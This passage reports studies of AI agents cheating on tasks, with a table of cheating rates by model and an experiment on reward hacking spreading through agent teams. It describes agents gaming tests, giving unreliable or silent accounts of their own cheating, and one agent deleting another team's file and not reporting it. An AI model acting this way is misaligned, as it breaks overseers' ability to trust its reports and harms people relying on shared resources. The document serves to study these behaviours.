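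AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less, and concluded that training methods substantially affect cheating. It also found that models' accounts of their own behaviour were unreliable. When asked afterwards, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and they often didn't mention it in their written reasoning. Some discussed the rules and cheated anyway, so their reasoning did not reliably predict what they would do. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* notes that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions before carrying them out.

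The security startup Gray Swan has tested 20 models on more ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the share of runs in which each agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. The table combines figures from the tracker with others from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

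| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Some of the strongest models available cheated least, so high capability doesn't require frequent cheating. But capability doesn't fully explain the ranking. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are the top two models on Epoch's benchmark index, yet one cheited five times as often as the other. Google's two newer models cheated much less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, which might be because they are more capable, Google trained them differently or they were better at recognising a test. The models differ in many ways, so differences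 in their cheating rates don't establish a cause.

The rates also depend on what the testers can detect. NIST, the US standards institute, cautions that its counts of cheating reflect what its review tool picked up and are not an absolute claim about any model's behaviour.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 controlled experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94% cheated if the record showed that the teammate's cheat had been accepted. When Vaid changed only the label on the cheat, nearly every agent copied a cheat labelled "accepted", and most copied one labelled "rejected". When the record showed that an AI reviewer had turned the cheat down,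 34% still cheated.

The effect carried over when agents were given a different problem and an empty record. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen only an empty record. Seeing what its teammates do can therefore change an agent's behaviour about as much as replacing it with another company's model, and a low cheating rate when an agent works alone may not reliably predict how it will behave in a team.
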